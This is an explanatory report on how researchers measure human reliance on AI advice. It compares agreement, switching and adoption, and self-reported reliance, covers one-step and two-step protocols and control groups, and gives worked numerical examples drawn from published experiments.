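# Measuring human reliance on AI: agreement, adoption and self-reported reliance compared

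## What reliance is and what the three measures record

People rely on an AI system when they let its output shape their own decisions or work. A doctor relies on a diagnostic system when its suggestion changes what she prescribes, and a programmer relies on a coding assistant when he puts its code into his product. People can accept wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or reject correct advice, which is called underreliance. To find out how often either happens, researchers first need a way to tell how much a person relied on the system.

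Most methods for measuring reliance on AI come from older research on how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement in that research, the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Around 2020, a wave of studies used an AI system as the advisor, typically a model that predicts a single label. Here, "advice" means the AI's recommended answer to a case on which the human has the final say.

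Researchers can measure reliance by how often the person's final answer matches the AI's advice (agreement), by how often or how much the person took up the AI's output (adoption), or by how much the person says they relied on it (perceived reliance). These measures use different data from the same session, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same user.

### Reliance, trust and uptake

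Trust is an attitude towards the AI system, and it may or may not lead to reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for keeping the two apart (XAI is explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people). They use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They define reliance as "a user's behavior that follows from the advice of the system". Researchers can record behaviour directly, but they have to ask people about their attitudes, which they do with rating scales.

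Two experiments that they discuss both report on trust but measure different things. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and reported that heatmaps and examples increased trust in the machine's predictions, by which they meant the percentage of cases in which people relied on the prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions through different interfaces, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations did not change it. These results may not conflict, since the first team measured behaviour and the second an attitude. Two years after their experiment, Lai and Tan drew this distinction themselves in a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, written with three co-authors. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls trust and reliance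 two different constructs, and lists workload, time constraints, effort, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other influences on whether people rely on a system or ignore it.

People's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) also describes "reliance without trust", where people rely on a system with little or no trust in it. A clerk who doubts a system's output may still pass it on because she does not have the hour it would take to check it.

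Defining reliance as behaviour that follows from advice implies that the advice caused the behaviour. A session record shows the answers people gave, but an answer that matches the advice may not have been caused by it. Behavioural measures are therefore still indirect, though they are closer to reliance than a trust scale is. They differ mainly in how far they rule out coincidental matches.

Reliance also differs from the spread of AI tools through a profession or a population, which many authors call "adoption". *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), based on 16 interviews with decision-makers in four domains, uses the word for people bringing AI tools into their workflows. A hospital where every doctor opens the diagnostic system has complete adoption in this sense, even if the doctors overrule the system whenever they disagree. "Uptake" is the better word for this spread, because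 "adoption" can then refer to what a person does with a particular output.

### One decision in time order

In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) gave 120 medical students 20 prescription problems each. Their experiment includes all the moments that matter for measuring reliance.

Each student first reads a case. In one, a 54-year-old woman with a history of hyperthyroidism has insomnia, chest discomfort and a heart rate of 160, and the student must choose among five drugs. One drug is correct, though the student may pick two. The student makes this first judgement alone. ChatGPT 4.0 then gives its advice, recommending option D, propranolol, and explaining why. The student chooses again, and this second choice is the final answer. A computer decided at random whether to pay participants for their first or their second choices, so they had a reason to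 take both seriously.

Researchers usually give questionnaires after the last case. Wang and colleagues assessed students before and after the experiment, including their trust in algorithms. Participants learn the true answer last. Wang and colleagues had the answers from the start, since the problems came from a bank of examination questions, but they told students nothing about their accuracy until the end. Outside the laboratory, it may be a long time before anyone knows the true answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the consequences of advice or planning can take days or weeks to unfold, and that career or relationship advice has no clear benchmark of correctness.

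The measures take their data from these moments as follows.

| Measure | First judgement | Advice | Final answer | Questionnaire | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adoption, as a change of answer | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Perceived reliance | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Overreliance and underreliance | in some versions | yes | yes | no | yes |

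None of the three measures yields a result before the final answer exists, which limits how the result can be used. The user's first judgement is the item most often missing, because in a one-step protocol the user sees the advice at once. Researchers can then only estimate what people would have answered alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by comparing people who received advice with a control group who had no AI. This method produces a rate for each case across a group of people, but provides no information about any individual.

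It can also be hard to tell what the AI advised. In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked with an AI assistant, and decided again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but never recommended a decision, so the researchers inferred that it was advising rejection and counted a switch to rejection as following its advice. The inference is reasonable, but a participant who switched for a different reason would also count as having followed the AI.

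Decisions give one data point per case, whereas a questionnaire after the task gives one per session, so it cannot show on which case the person relied on the system. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) follows the usual split, measuring agreement and switching from the individual decisions and trust from a post-task questionnaire.

### Agreement, adoption and perceived reliance

Agreement is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's advice. It needs the least data and works even when the user answers only once. But it also counts cases in which the user would have given that answer anyway, so Ibrahim and colleagues object that it does not separate people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgement agrees with it.

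Adoption means taking the AI's output into one's own answer or product, not merely arriving at the same answer. When the user has given a first answer, researchers measure how often users who initially disagreed with the AI changed to its answer (the switch fraction). For numerical estimates, they measure how far the user moved towards the advice (the weight of advice). In writing or coding, they may instead measure how much of the AI's text ended up in the product. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives the formal reason for considering only disagreements. When the human and the AI recommend the same thing, choosing one recommendation cannot be distinguished from choosing the other, so the level of reliance is undefined. However, a count of switches omits cases where a wavering user saw the AI give the same answer and stopped checking, even though the AI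 shaped her work.

Perceived reliance is how much users say they relied on the AI, usually on a rating scale. It can capture influence that logs don't record, such as an argument from the AI that a user weighed and then rejected, but it depends on users noticing and remembering that influence. It is easy to confuse with trust and intended reliance. A trust rating measures what the user thinks of the system. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured "intended reliance" by asking participants whether they would be willing to rely on the system in later tasks, so their answers are forecasts and not reports of what they did.

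### How authors use the words

Published studies do not keep to these definitions. The clearest case is again the prescription experiment. Wang and colleagues describe "AI adoption" as whether participants changed their choices after the advice, and then compute it in two ways. Their main measure counts a case as adoption if the student's choice included the AI's option either before or after the advice. By that measure, adoption ranged from 95.3% to 97.6% across the three payment schemes. Their adjusted measure counts only active changes towards the advice, and it ranged from 47.3% to 48.9%.

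The gap consists of the 48.5% of cases in which the first choice already contained the AI's option and the student made no move towards the advice. The main measure is therefore close to plain agreement. The adjusted measure divides by all cases, so it is not a switch fraction either. The first choice lacked the AI's option in 37.8% of all cases. The student then took it up in 34.3% of all cases, which is about 91% of those where the first choice lacked it. The same decisions can therefore be reported as "adoption" of 97%, 48% or 91%, and a reader cannot tell from the word alone which measure an author used.

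Other papers use the labels differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reserves "adopt" for the narrower sense of taking AI advice after an initial disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* reports how often humans were "agreeing with AI advice", but computes that rate only over initial disagreements, which most researchers would call switching. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) use "utilization" for accepting or rejecting suggestions and describe it as what users do, but they group trust and reliance under what users say. That is nearly the opposite of the distinction Scharowski and colleagues make. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) includes studies that used agreement and switching percentages to assess trust.

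In this report, agreement means that the user's final answer matches the AI's advice, whatever the reason. Adoption means that the user takes the AI's output into their own answer or product. Perceived reliance means the user's own report of how much they relied on the AI. When a study uses different terms, its measure is classified here by how it was calculated.

### Which measures researchers use

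In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how experiments measure appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. They searched SCOPUS in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library in December 2025 for work from 2018 onwards, using terms such as "appropriate reliance", "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". From the 729 results, they kept only peer-reviewed full papers, then only studies of human participants making decisions with AI, and finally only quantitative studies with at least one objective metric of appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. Twenty-two papers remained, and a check of their reference lists added none.

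| Measure | Studies, of 22 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire measures of any kind | 20 | what users report about themselves or the AI |
| Accuracy | 16 | how often the final answer is correct |
| Overreliance | 13 | accepting wrong advice |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 10 | changing to the right answer when the user was first wrong and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 9 | keeping the right answer when the AI was wrong |
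| Agreement fraction | 8 | final answers that equal the advice |
| Switch fraction | 8 | changes to the AI's answer after initial disagreement |
| Underreliance | 8 | rejecting correct advice |

The count for switching is slightly uncertain, since the paper's appendix lists seven studies and not eight. All seven also report agreement.

These figures do not describe the whole field, because the third filter removed every study that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and every study that used only questionnaires. The eight agreement studies show how often researchers add agreement to a correctness-based measure, but not how many use agreement alone. The sample is also small enough for one group's habits to affect the counts. Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju co-wrote five of the eight agreement studies, including *Knowing About Knowing*, and those five make up half of the RAIR count.

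Almost all the studies in the sample used questionnaires, but to measure things other than reliance. Eight studies asked people how confident they were in their decisions, five used a scale of trust in automation, five asked about mental demand and four asked for a rating of trust. Raees and Papangelis do not list self-rated reliance among the questionnaire measures, but every measure they list occurs in at least two studies, so they could have left out a measure used only once.

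The older survey by Lai and colleagues, which covered studies from 2018 to 2021, had broader inclusion criteria because it did not require a measure of appropriate reliance. Its summary of metrics cites 15 papers for agreement with or acceptance of the AI's suggestions, six for switching, two for weight of advice, 15 for self-reported trust and one for self-reported agreement or reliance.

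## Choosing the procedure and recording the data

Researchers have to choose their measures before collecting data, because they cannot recover a user's first answer if they didn't ask for it during the session.

### The one-step and two-step protocols

In a one-step protocol, the user sees the case and the AI's advice together and gives a single answer. In a two-step protocol, the user first answers without the advice. The software saves that answer and shows the advice, and the user then keeps or changes the answer.

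| Measure | One-step | Two-step | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | yes | yes | compares only the final answer with the advice |
| Questionnaire on reliance | yes | yes | needs only the user's own report |
| Overreliance and underreliance | yes | yes | compare the final answer with the advice and the true answer |
| Switch fraction | no | yes | counts changes from the first answer to the AI's answer |
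| Weight of advice | no | yes | measures how far the user moved from a first estimate |
| RAIR | no | yes | covers only cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right |
| RSR | no | yes | covers only cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong |

In a one-step protocol, the count of overreliance includes mistakes that users would have made alone. This is one reason researchers who study appropriate reliance prefer two-step protocols. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a protocol with two or more steps and four used a one-step protocol, so at least two used both.

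### How asking for a first answer can change reliance

The two-step protocol provides more data, but it may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. People are often reluctant to reverse a decision. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several explanations from psychology, including sunk costs (the effort already spent) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). It adds that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption. A user who has committed to an answer may therefore reject advice she would have accepted if she had seen it at the start.

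Answering first may also make people think harder, which lets them check the advice against their own reasoning. People who see the advice immediately may instead anchor on it, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. Commitment to their first answer should make people reject more advice of every kind, while harder thinking should mainly make them reject wrong advice. Researchers therefore have to analyze correct and wrong advice separately to distinguish the two effects.

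*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they follow an AI system. It analysed data from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each pictured meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, picking each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks, with a different design in each block. Two questions were for practice, and six came with wrong suggestions.

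In two of the designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other designs were "cognitive forcing functions", meant to interrupt quick, unreflective decisions. In these, participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, clicked a button to request it, or answered alone first and could then update their answer. When the AI was wrong, participants chose to remove the ingredient it named 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. For the full decision, including the replacement, the figures were 30% and 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

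Fogliato and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people rely less on wrong advice in a two-step workflow. That claim is stronger than the data support, because the 48% pools all three forcing designs. The three did not differ significantly from one another, but the pooled figure does not isolate the effect of the two-step design. The forcing designs also did not improve accuracy over all questions, which suggests that participants who used them rejected some correct suggestions too.

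Fogliato and colleagues compared the two protocols directly in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, 11 of whom used a one-step protocol and 8 a two-step protocol. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided for each whether any of 33 possible findings was present. The advice came from a real AI system that their employer was considering using. The system displayed its confidence in each finding and put a red flag on those with a confidence of 60% or more.

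The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. These figures look high partly because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of them, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched it on 89%. On the flagged findings, which are more informative, the one-step group agreed with the AI 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant by the researchers' lenient threshold (p < 0.1, one-sided).

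The flag itself seems to have influenced the one-step group. These radiologists marked 48% of the findings just above the AI's threshold as present, but only 20% of those just below it. In the two-step group, the figures were 40% and 25%. Some gap would exist without the AI, since findings the AI is more confident about may also be easier for people to see. But the gap was almost twice as large when radiologists saw the flags from the start.

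Radiologists in the two-step group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the number of findings on which they had first disagreed with the AI. This fits the idea that people commit to their first answer, although confident experts might also have ignored the advice for good reasons. On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, the two-step group was slightly less accurate than the one-step group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%). They followed the AI less in both cases, which also points towards commitment. They also rated the AI as less useful, so the protocol can affect questionnaire answers as well as decisions.

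Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite of Buçinca's result, with more overreliance in the two-step protocol. Researchers therefore cannot correct two-step results by a fixed amount. To learn how people will use a product that shows its advice immediately, they can randomly assign participants to one protocol or the other and compare agreement, which both protocols record.

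### What a control group can replace

A control group without AI can replace some of the information that a first answer provides. Buçinca and colleagues had such a group answer the same questions. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time without AI, 27% with the forcing designs, and 8% when the suggestion appeared at once. Over all questions, people did better with AI (56% to 57%) than without it (42%). Comparison with the control group therefore showed that the AI helped overall but that its wrong suggestions did harm, without anyone in the one-step conditions having to commit to an answer first.

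A control group also gives a baseline for agreement. If unaided people reach the AI's answer in 70% of cases and people with advice reach it in 80%, the advice raised agreement by ten percentage points. This average hides changes that cancel out. Some people resist advice they did not ask for, and if the advice moves as many people away from the AI's answer as toward it, both groups will agree with the AI at the same rate.

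Sometimes the group averages are far enough apart to show roughly how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. If 49% of answers would have been right without AI, and only 8% were right with wrong advice, then the advice turned at least 41% of answers from right to wrong. The share could be as high as 49%, if every answer that was right despite the advice would have been wrong without it. This assumes that the groups were equally good at the task, which random assignment makes likely in a large sample.

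A control group provides no information about individuals, so it cannot be used to calculate a user's switch fraction, weight of advice, RAIR or RSR. Giving each user a separate set of cases to solve alone does not make this possible either, because it measures how good the user is at the task but not on which of the advised cases the user would have disagreed with the AI.

### Other choices that affect the results

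Only wrong recommendations provide data on overreliance, so their number limits how precisely researchers can measure it. Participants in Buçinca's experiment saw three wrong suggestions with each design, so one person's rate of overreliance with a design could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three cases per person are enough to compare large groups, but not to describe individuals. Measuring RSR takes even more wrong recommendations, because it excludes cases where the user's initial answer was also wrong.

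Researchers can add wrong recommendations by making the session longer or by making the AI less accurate. A less accurate AI gives people more reason to doubt it, so they may behave differently. But if the AI is much better than people at the task, always following it is a sensible strategy, and researchers learn little about whether people can recognise its mistakes. Spillner and colleagues avoided this problem by first testing people on their task. People were right 70% of the time, so the researchers used an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%).

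They had to simulate this AI because real models were right more than 95% of the time on the same data. Simulation lets researchers decide how often the AI is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes. But Lai and colleagues warn that a real model's complex behaviour is hard to imitate, and that unrealistic mistakes can make the results less valid. In Buçinca's experiment, for example, the AI made only one kind of mistake, overlooking the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggesting a replacement for the next highest. Users of a real system may face mistakes that are harder to spot. Raees and Papangelis counted 15 experiments with real AI systems and seven with simulated ones. Researchers can also use a real system and select the cases, as Fogliato and colleagues did by including a large share of X-rays on which experts had disagreed.

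Participants who learn the correct answer after each case can judge how accurate they and the AI are, so their reliance may change during the session. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 participants solved logic problems with AI advice, and some received a tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Those who had overestimated their own performance relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, although He, Kuiper and Gadiraju describe the improvement as limited and not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse, perhaps because they came to feel superior to the AI. Withholding feedback keeps conditions more stable across cases. Feedback makes sense when the system's eventual users will also learn quickly whether they were right, and researchers should then analyse early and late cases separately.

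Stakes matter because checking advice takes effort. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people accept wrong advice less often when a correct answer is worth more to them. Experiments with low stakes may therefore exaggerate overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2.50 and gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches, so most people had little chance of earning more by trying harder. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone the same amount and asked them to imagine working in a student support office. Hiring professionals does not fully solve the problem of low stakes. The radiologists knew the task from their daily work, but the X-rays came from past examinations, so their answers did not affect any dog's treatment.

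Researchers also must decide when to ask people about their reliance. Buçinca and colleagues gave a questionnaire after each block, because participants used a different design in each and a single questionnaire at the end would have mixed their answers about the two designs. Fogliato and colleagues asked after every X-ray whether the AI had helped, and added a longer questionnaire at the end. A question after each case links the user's report to a particular decision, but it may change how the user treats the next case. Researchers should ask before they reveal anyone's score, since a user who has just learned that the AI was often wrong may be less willing to admit relying on it.

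### What to record

For each case, the software should save the user's first answer, the advice, the final answer, the true answer, the case's position in the sequence and the time of each action. If the AI writes a new response for every user, researchers need to keep the full text, because two users may receive different advice on the same case. Questionnaire answers should be kept in a separate record linked to the user or case they describe.

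Four invented records show how the saved answers lead to the categories that the measures use.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | True answer | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | both right | no change |
| no | yes | yes | yes | user wrong, AI right | switched |
| no | yes | no | no | user right, AI wrong | kept the first answer |
| no | no | no | yes | both wrong | no change |

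The next table totals such records for two users, A and B, again with invented numbers. Each user judges 100 cases in a two-step protocol. Each case has two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80 of the 100.

| First answer and advice | A: cases | A: switched | B: cases | B: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| User wrong, AI right | 10 | 3 | 35 | 25 |
| User right, AI wrong | 10 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
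| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 4 | 100 | 34 |

Each case has only two possible answers, so a user and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer. When A or B disagrees with the advice, exactly one side is therefore right. Neither ever changes a first answer that already matches the advice.

After the last case, both users rate how much they relied on the AI on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means more reliance. A answers 6 and B answers 3.

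## Measuring agreement between the user's answers and the AI's

The formula for the agreement fraction is:

agreement fraction = final answers that equal the advice / all decisions

User A's first answer matched the AI's in 80 of the 100 cases (70 where both were right and 10 where both were wrong). A then switched to the AI's answer in 4 more, so A's agreement fraction is (80 + 4) / 100, or 84%. User B started with 50 matches and switched in 34 more cases, which gives (50 + 34) / 100, also 84%.

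Users A and B ended up with the AI's answer equally often, and agreement measures only this final overlap. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a hospital can use it to work out how many decisions would change if the AI decided alone, which is 16 in 100 for either user.

Agreement is popular because a company can compute it from the logs of a product already in use, without users' first answers or the correct answers. But it needs a fair number of cases. With 100 cases, a rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 16 cases, a rate near 70% has a margin of about 23 points, which is too wide to draw many conclusions about one person.

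### Coincidental agreement

Most of A's agreement is coincidental, since 80 of the 84 matches existed before A saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such matches when judging reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* still measures agreement, but also reports the switch fraction, which excludes these cases.

One correction is to subtract the rate at which unaided answers match the AI's. Lai and colleagues' survey lists a measure of this kind as "model influence", the difference in agreement between people who had the AI's help and people who did not. For A and B, the baseline is how often their own first answers matched the AI's. The advice raised A's agreement by 4 percentage points (84 − 80) and B's by 34 (84 − 50).

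In a one-step protocol, the baseline has to come from a control group that is as good at the task as the advised group and makes similar mistakes. The result holds only for the group as a whole. Suppose A and B had seen the advice from the start, and a control group of people like them had matched the AI in 65% of cases, the average of 80% and 50%. Subtracting 65 from 84 would give 19 points for each user and hide the difference between them.

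Subtraction also ignores how far agreement could have risen. A could have gained at most 20 points and B could have gained 50. *Beyond AI advice* adjusts for this by dividing the change on each case by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. If 40% of the control group disagreed and only 10% of the advised group did, the advice closed 30 of a possible 40 points, an acceptance rate of 75%. The researchers set the rate to zero where the whole control group already agreed with the AI. This pulls the average down, because a case in which nobody could have changed counts as a rejection. They also set it to zero where the advised group moved away from the AI, which pulls the average up because it removes random variation below zero but not above it.

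Another correction needs no control group on the same cases, only accuracy rates. Let p_h be the share of cases the human gets right alone and p_a the share the AI gets right. With two possible answers, they match when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected match rate is

p_h p_a + (1 − p_h)(1 − p_a)

A's first answers and the AI's answers were each right in 80% of cases, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. B's first answers were right in 60% of cases, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%.

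| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 84% | 84% |
| Observed initial matches | 80% | 50% |
| Matches expected if errors were independent | 68% | 56% |
| Agreement minus observed matches | 4 points | 34 points |
| Agreement minus expected matches | 16 points | 28 points |

The formula ranks the users correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 12, because neither user's errors were independent of the AI's. A and the AI were both wrong in 10 cases, compared with 4 expected if their errors were independent, and B and the AI were both wrong in 5, compared with 8 expected.

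We should expect A's pattern in practice, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Suppose a person and an AI are each right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Both are right 80% of the time overall, so the formula predicts 68% agreement. But even if their errors are independent within each kind of case, they will agree in about 90% of the easy cases and 54% of the hard ones, or roughly 72% overall. Anyone using the formula would then attribute the extra agreement to the advice, when it came from shared difficulty. The formula also requires the true answers, and not needing them is one of the advantages of measuring agreement. It is best used for rough checks, such as interpreting a published agreement rate when the only other thing known is how accurate people are without help.

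### How the task changes the rate

Agreement also depends on the task. The next table uses the same formula to show how often users who ignore the AI would still agree with it. For questions with four options, the second term of the formula is divided by three, on the assumption that mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

| User's accuracy alone | Options | AI right 60% | AI right 80% | AI right 95% |
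|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| 80% | 4 | 51% | 65% | 76% |
| 60% | 2 | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| 60% | 4 | 41% | 51% | 58% |

The same user will agree more often with a more accurate AI, even if they never look at its advice. Harder cases reduce agreement because the user makes more mistakes. Adding answer options reduces agreement mainly when the user and the AI both make many mistakes, because with more than two options they can both be wrong and still give different answers. A user who guesses at random will match the advice half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

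Agreement rates from different studies cannot be compared directly. In *Knowing About Knowing*, people chose among four answers to each logic problem, the AI was right on two thirds of them, and average agreement was 66.5%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two answers, the AI was right 75% of the time, and agreement was 69.5%. The two rates are similar, but blind guessing would have produced 25% agreement in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

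Rates can differ almost as much within one experiment. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had three AI advisers. Agreement in the three tasks was 97%, 91% and 93% when the advisers were unanimous, and 73%, 70% and 67% when they were split. The advice probably caused part of this gap, because participants also switched to the AI's answer most often when the advisers were unanimous. Some of the gap may also be coincidence, since cases on which several AI systems agree are often easy for people too.

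### Comparing agreement between randomly assigned groups

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows what agreement can establish without a control group or the answers people would give before seeing the AI's. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a verdict from an AI system built on the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

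Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned people to four versions of the display. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts with explanations. The main outcome was whether the final decision was correct, but they also reported how often people followed right and wrong advice, and these figures add up to the agreement fraction.

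| Display | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| With partial verdicts and explanations | 74.1% | 66.9% |

The 64.9% in the first row does not measure how much people relied on the AI, because some agreement can be coincidental. If people would have been right about 60% of the listings alone, independent errors would produce 55% agreement with no reliance. The rise from 64.9% to 74.1% is easier to interpret. Similar people in each group judged listings from the same pool with the same AI, so coincidental agreement should have been about equal across groups. Subtracting one group's rate from another's cancels it out, and the display probably caused the remaining difference of about 9 points.

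Agreement with correct advice rose from 67.8% with the plainest display to 77.4% with the fullest, and agreement with wrong advice rose almost as much, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Decisions improved because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they became better at judging its advice.

On listings where the two partial verdicts matched, showing them raised agreement with correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and with wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Where they conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so a match was no evidence that the overall verdict was right, but people seem to have treated it as evidence.

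### REL-A.I. and reliance on wording

An earlier experiment with language models, *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), avoided coincidental agreement by never showing the AI's answer. People played a trivia game in which they saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the opening words of the AI's response, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then chose either to rely on the hidden answer or to look up the answer themselves later. Relying earned points if the AI was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking up the answer scored zero. The points did not affect anyone's pay.

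The result is a reliance rate, the share of questions on which players chose to rely on the AI. It is not an agreement fraction, because players had no AI answer to match. The measure suits research on wording because the phrase is nearly the only information players have. The phrases came from nine publicly available language models. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

Players' reliance depended on more than the confidence a phrase expressed. They relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the AI otherwise sounded certain than when it sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance by 1.7 percentage points on average.

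Zhou and colleagues also report a much larger difference, of 30%, linked to how competent players thought the AI was. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers grouped players by their own ratings of the AI's competence. Players inclined to rely on the AI may have rated it as competent for the same reason.

One limitation of hiding the answer is that a player who knows that the capital of Estonia is Tallinn cannot check whether the AI got it right, whereas users of a real chatbot can reject an answer that looks wrong. The reliance rate therefore measures how willing people are to depend on an AI given how it talks, which may differ from how often they accept what it tells them.

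### When researchers cannot collect a first answer

Old logs contain no answers that users gave before seeing the AI's advice, and neither do the records of products that show advice immediately. Agreement is often the only behavioural measure available in these cases, and it still supports some conclusions.

The agreement rate sets an upper limit on how often the user adopted the advice, because a user whose final answer differs from the advice did not adopt it. A and B can each have taken their answer from the AI in at most 84% of cases, but this limit is not very informative, since they switched in only 4% and 34%. The limit is more useful when agreement is low. If a doctor's final diagnosis matches the AI's in 20% of cases, she adopted its advice in at most 20%.

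Agreement can also show changes in reliance over time, as long as the AI and the mix of cases stay the same. If a company updates its model and agreement rises from 70% to 80%, users may be relying on it more, or the new model may more often give the answer they would have chosen anyway.

Where it is safe, the company can find out by hiding the advice on a small random share of cases and recording what the AI would have recommended. The match rate on those cases is a baseline for the same users and the same kind of work. It can also show differences between individual users, which an ordinary control group cannot do. With the advice hidden, A would match the AI about 80% of the time and B about 50%. But each user needs many hidden cases. Even with 100, the margin of error is 8 to 10 points either way, which is small enough to tell A from B but too large to confirm that the advice changed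 A's answers at all.

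## Measuring whether users change their answer after advice

Researchers who have users' first answers do not need to estimate coincidental agreement, because they can leave out the cases where the first answer already matched the advice.

### The switch fraction

The formula for the switch fraction is:

switch fraction = cases where the user changed to the AI's answer / cases where the first answer differed from the advice

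User A's first answer differed from the AI's in 20 cases, and A switched in 4 of them, a switch fraction of 20%. User B's first answer differed in 50 cases, and B switched in 34, a switch fraction of 68%. Both users have an agreement fraction of 84%, but when their first answer differed from the AI's, B switched more than three times as often as A.

The AI was right in 10 of A's 20 disagreements with it and in 35 of B's 50. B therefore had better reason to switch, and A is not necessarily the more stubborn user. Judging whether the switches were wise requires measures that use the correct answer, such as RAIR and RSR.

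When a question has more than two options, a user may also respond to the advice by choosing a third answer. The formula does not count this as a switch, even if the user would have kept their first answer without the advice.

The usual source for the measure is Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), who defined it and the agreement fraction in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They described both as measures of trust, although both record behaviour.

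Later papers use similar names for different calculations. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives Yin's formula in its review of earlier work, but also uses "switch fraction" for its own measure, which divides by all recommendations. By that measure, A scores 4% and B 34%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports a "switch percentage", the share of trials in which participants chose the AI's prediction as their final one.

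### How stated accuracy affects switching

Yin and colleagues tested whether people follow a model more often after reading that it is accurate. They recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about both people, including one person's ratings of the other, and predicted whether the rater would want to meet again. They then saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could revise their own.

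The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, or to read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same dates, and 80% of those predictions were correct.

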